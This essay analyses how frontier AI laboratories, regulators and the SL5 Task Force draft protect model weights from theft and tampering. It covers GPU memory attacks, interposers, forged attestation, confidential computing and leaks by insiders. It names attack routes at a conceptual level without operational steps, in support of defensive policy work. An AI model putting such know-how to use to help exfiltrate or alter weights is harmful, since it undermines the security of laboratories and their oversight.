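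On 19 October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers (whole machines without a provider's virtual machines). It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its hardening list by July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate research as early as the start of 2027, so a model may reach the point at which Anthropic recommends SL4 before the hardening is finished.

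The other project deals with tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. Signing alone shows only that nobody changed a token after the model produced it. The weight check is more useful against bit flips, although Anthropic does not explain in the roadmap how it works. If it recomputes a sample of answers on a separate machine, it should also catch tampering like GPUBreach's, which altered library code and left the weights unchanged.

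### Other laboratories and the law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" capability threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to state how well the company should protect a given model. A laboratory that adopts SL4 this way also takes on RAND's conditions for confidential computing, including protection against physical attacks, which makers of commercial GPUs do not promise.

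GovAI says frameworks like these provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but lets them choose the measures.

SB 53 counts the theft or alteration of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a stolen model until somebody had used it to hurt people. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, and any deliberate and malicious change to them, even if no harm has resulted. This would be a better rule for attacks on memory, whose effects may take a long time to appear.

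The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more technical detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers they expect. For unreleased weights, the measures include confidential computing, where appropriate, while a model is running, and site inspections for unauthorised devices. An inspection could find an interposer, but only if the inspectors open the servers.

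### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has produced the most detailed public requirements for hardware. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They worked with security staff from frontier laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists, and they thank the security chiefs of several of these organisations without claiming their endorsement. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

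The draft is meant to defend against a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers insiders, physical intrusion, side channels and supply-chain tampering. It also covers sabotage, because it aims to protect the integrity of models as well as their secrecy, whereas RAND's levels cover only theft.

The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that are each inside a single building (not the processor feature of the same name). The larger network around them would have no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code could run next to the weights, and nobody could write and run code interactively there. Experiments that models design and run themselves would run elsewhere in the network. This would keep most untrusted programs away from the GPUs that hold the weights, and GPUBreach starts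 from an untrusted program running on the GPU.

Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to protect themselves from their host. The accelerator, not the CPU, would control which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host could not override this even with full administrator rights. Links between accelerators would carry only encrypted data. Tamper protection would cover every place where secret data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's memory as well as its processor. If the hardware detected an attack, it might erase the data.

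NVIDIA's current products do not meet these requirements, since Blackwell still relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that, even with encryption, a hostile host might combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. As possible remedies, they suggest having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved order or merging a whole workload into one program that engineers have checked.

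Laboratories would have to ask chip makers for these features during chip design, since nobody can add them afterwards. Buyers would then test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The draft's examples of such tests cover memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware, but not Rowhammer. Thiergart and colleagues restricted this version to measures with long lead times, which may be why error-correction settings are missing too.

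The draft would mainly suit a laboratory whose models do research internally, because its network prohibits external connections and so could not serve a public chatbot. A company that serves the same model to millions of customers would need another, less protected copy of the weights, and a thief would presumably target that copy first. Training a model across several sites might also be infeasible, because large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

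Some of the requirements depend on unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and list the exact limits on outgoing data as an open question. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a US national effort to solve such problems.

### Confidential inference in practice

Several companies already sell or describe services that hide customers' prompts from the people who run the servers. In one method that Google Cloud offers, the customer's software checks a server's attestation report, then encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that laboratories benefit too, because a thief trying to get the weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries, and calls this an important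 step towards SL5. A service open to the public still could not run on the isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose.

Vendors differ in how openly they describe the limits. In its *Security Model*, the model developer Cohere lists side channels and attacks that need "deep physical access", such as probing a chip, among the remaining risks of its service. The interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 needed only a short visit to the server, so a customer might not realise that this warning could cover those attacks.

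In their 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic present a reference design and do not claim that Anthropic runs its models this way. Eight months later, Anthropic still listed a study of full adoption of confidential computing as a possible project, so the technology probably covered at most part of its work then.

Much of the paper concerns who holds the key that decrypts the weights, and it compares three places to keep it. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the laboratory's administrator account there could change one access rule and then decrypt the weights. A key server run by the laboratory avoids this, but it is hard to build well and has to be reachable over an outside network. The third option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it out, as RAND requires from SL4 upward. Some current systems offer no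 permanent storage there, so the key would be lost if the environment stopped running.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load a model. This suits weights well because a server rarely reloads them. An attacker with a forged attestation report would have to use it during one of those short periods, when staff are more likely to be watching.

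Sending the key directly from the key service to the accelerator would avoid the weakest part of today's systems. The CPU would handle only encrypted weights and would not need a protected environment, and an interposer on the server's main memory would capture nothing useful. A borrowed GPU report should not help an attacker either, since the key would go to the GPU that had signed it. NVIDIA's current modes do not work this way, but the SL5 draft calls for the same kind of direct path.

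### Which measures still help if memory is readable

Many of these measures protect the approved route to the weights. An attacker who can read GPU memory bypasses that route, so some of the best-known controls do not stop the attack.

| Measure | Effect on a thief who can already read GPU memory |
|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Still helps, however the thief read the data |
| Network with no outside connection | Still helps; the copy has to leave by some other way |
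| Two people present at the hardware | Helps if the thief has to install or remove a device |
| Approved software only | Helps earlier, by keeping a hostile program off the GPU |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Little effect, because the thief never asks for access |
| Encrypted storage and attested release of keys | No effect on weights that a server has already loaded |
| CC mode | Blocks the host, but not a program inside the protected machine |
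| Checks that answers come from the right weights | No effect on theft; may reveal tampering |

The limit on outgoing traffic is the most valuable of these against a remote thief. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it works even if nobody notices the attempt. They accept that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. RAND's version would allow a one-terabyte model only about 400 tokens a second. A laboratory running thousands of AI researchers would exceed that immediately unless most of their output stayed inside. The draft therefore suggests removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only results and plans.

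Because a cap on the network does not stop somebody from carrying a copy of the weights out of the building, the draft also sets rules for staff. Two authorised staff must be present at all times in the areas that hold the hardware, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

### Commoner ways to steal a model

The best-documented leaks of weights involved people whom the owner had allowed to hold a copy, and needed no technical attack. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models on request, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights by attacking computer memory.

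This record is incomplete because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and attacks on memory may leave few traces. Expert opinion is consistent with the known cases, though. RAND's list of 38 routes, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes as "meaningfully distinct", has no entry for memory attacks. Anthropic made a similar judgement in May 2026 when it prioritised many small improvements over its isolated-network project, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link.

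Stealing weights from GPU memory takes more work than stealing the stored files, because the thief has to collect the model from many GPUs and put it back together. The stored files contain the whole model in order, and a thief with a stolen administrator account could decrypt them. Software flaws are also a more direct way in, since a flaw in the serving program may expose the weights without the attacker disturbing a memory cell.

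For most laboratories, defending against memory attacks is probably not the first priority. These attacks matter more once the easier routes are closed, or when an attacker has broken in by ordinary means but has only limited rights on a GPU and could use a memory attack as the next step.

These attacks require skill, but that may not protect laboratories for long. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, and AI agents have already found ways around Rowhammer defences whose designs were secret.

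### Requirements that the new evidence affects

Neither the SL5 draft nor the main text of Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a rule on ECC. Evidence from workstation cards supports requiring it, because ECC lengthened GPUThor's attack from about a minute to about four days. The delay helps little unless someone is monitoring the card, so the rule should also require staff to investigate memory errors. For HBM, the same rule would be a precaution, because nobody has flipped a bit in HBM on a working GPU.

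Rules on GPU sharing need to cover a laboratory's own programs as well as those of other customers. RAND's SL3 rule does not cover the laboratory's own programs. The SL5 draft calls for experiments to be run away from the weights, and a laboratory could adopt that separation without the rest of SL5. This would slow down some research, because fine-tuning and studies of a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights and would have to use code reviewed in advance.

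Who has had physical access to rented servers matters at lower security levels than the rules assume. RAND requires hardware that resists physical attack only at SL4 and above, and ASL-3 does not cover some of the insiders who could help install an interposer. But a criminal group that bribes a technician can now afford one. A rule for rented machines could require a record of everyone who has opened each server and an inspection on delivery.

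The attestation requirement has changed most. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that the provider must guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key, and listed forged reports as a risk of the technology. TEE.fail undermined that guarantee four months later. A key service should therefore also check a machine against the laboratory's own list of approved processors before it releases the weights.
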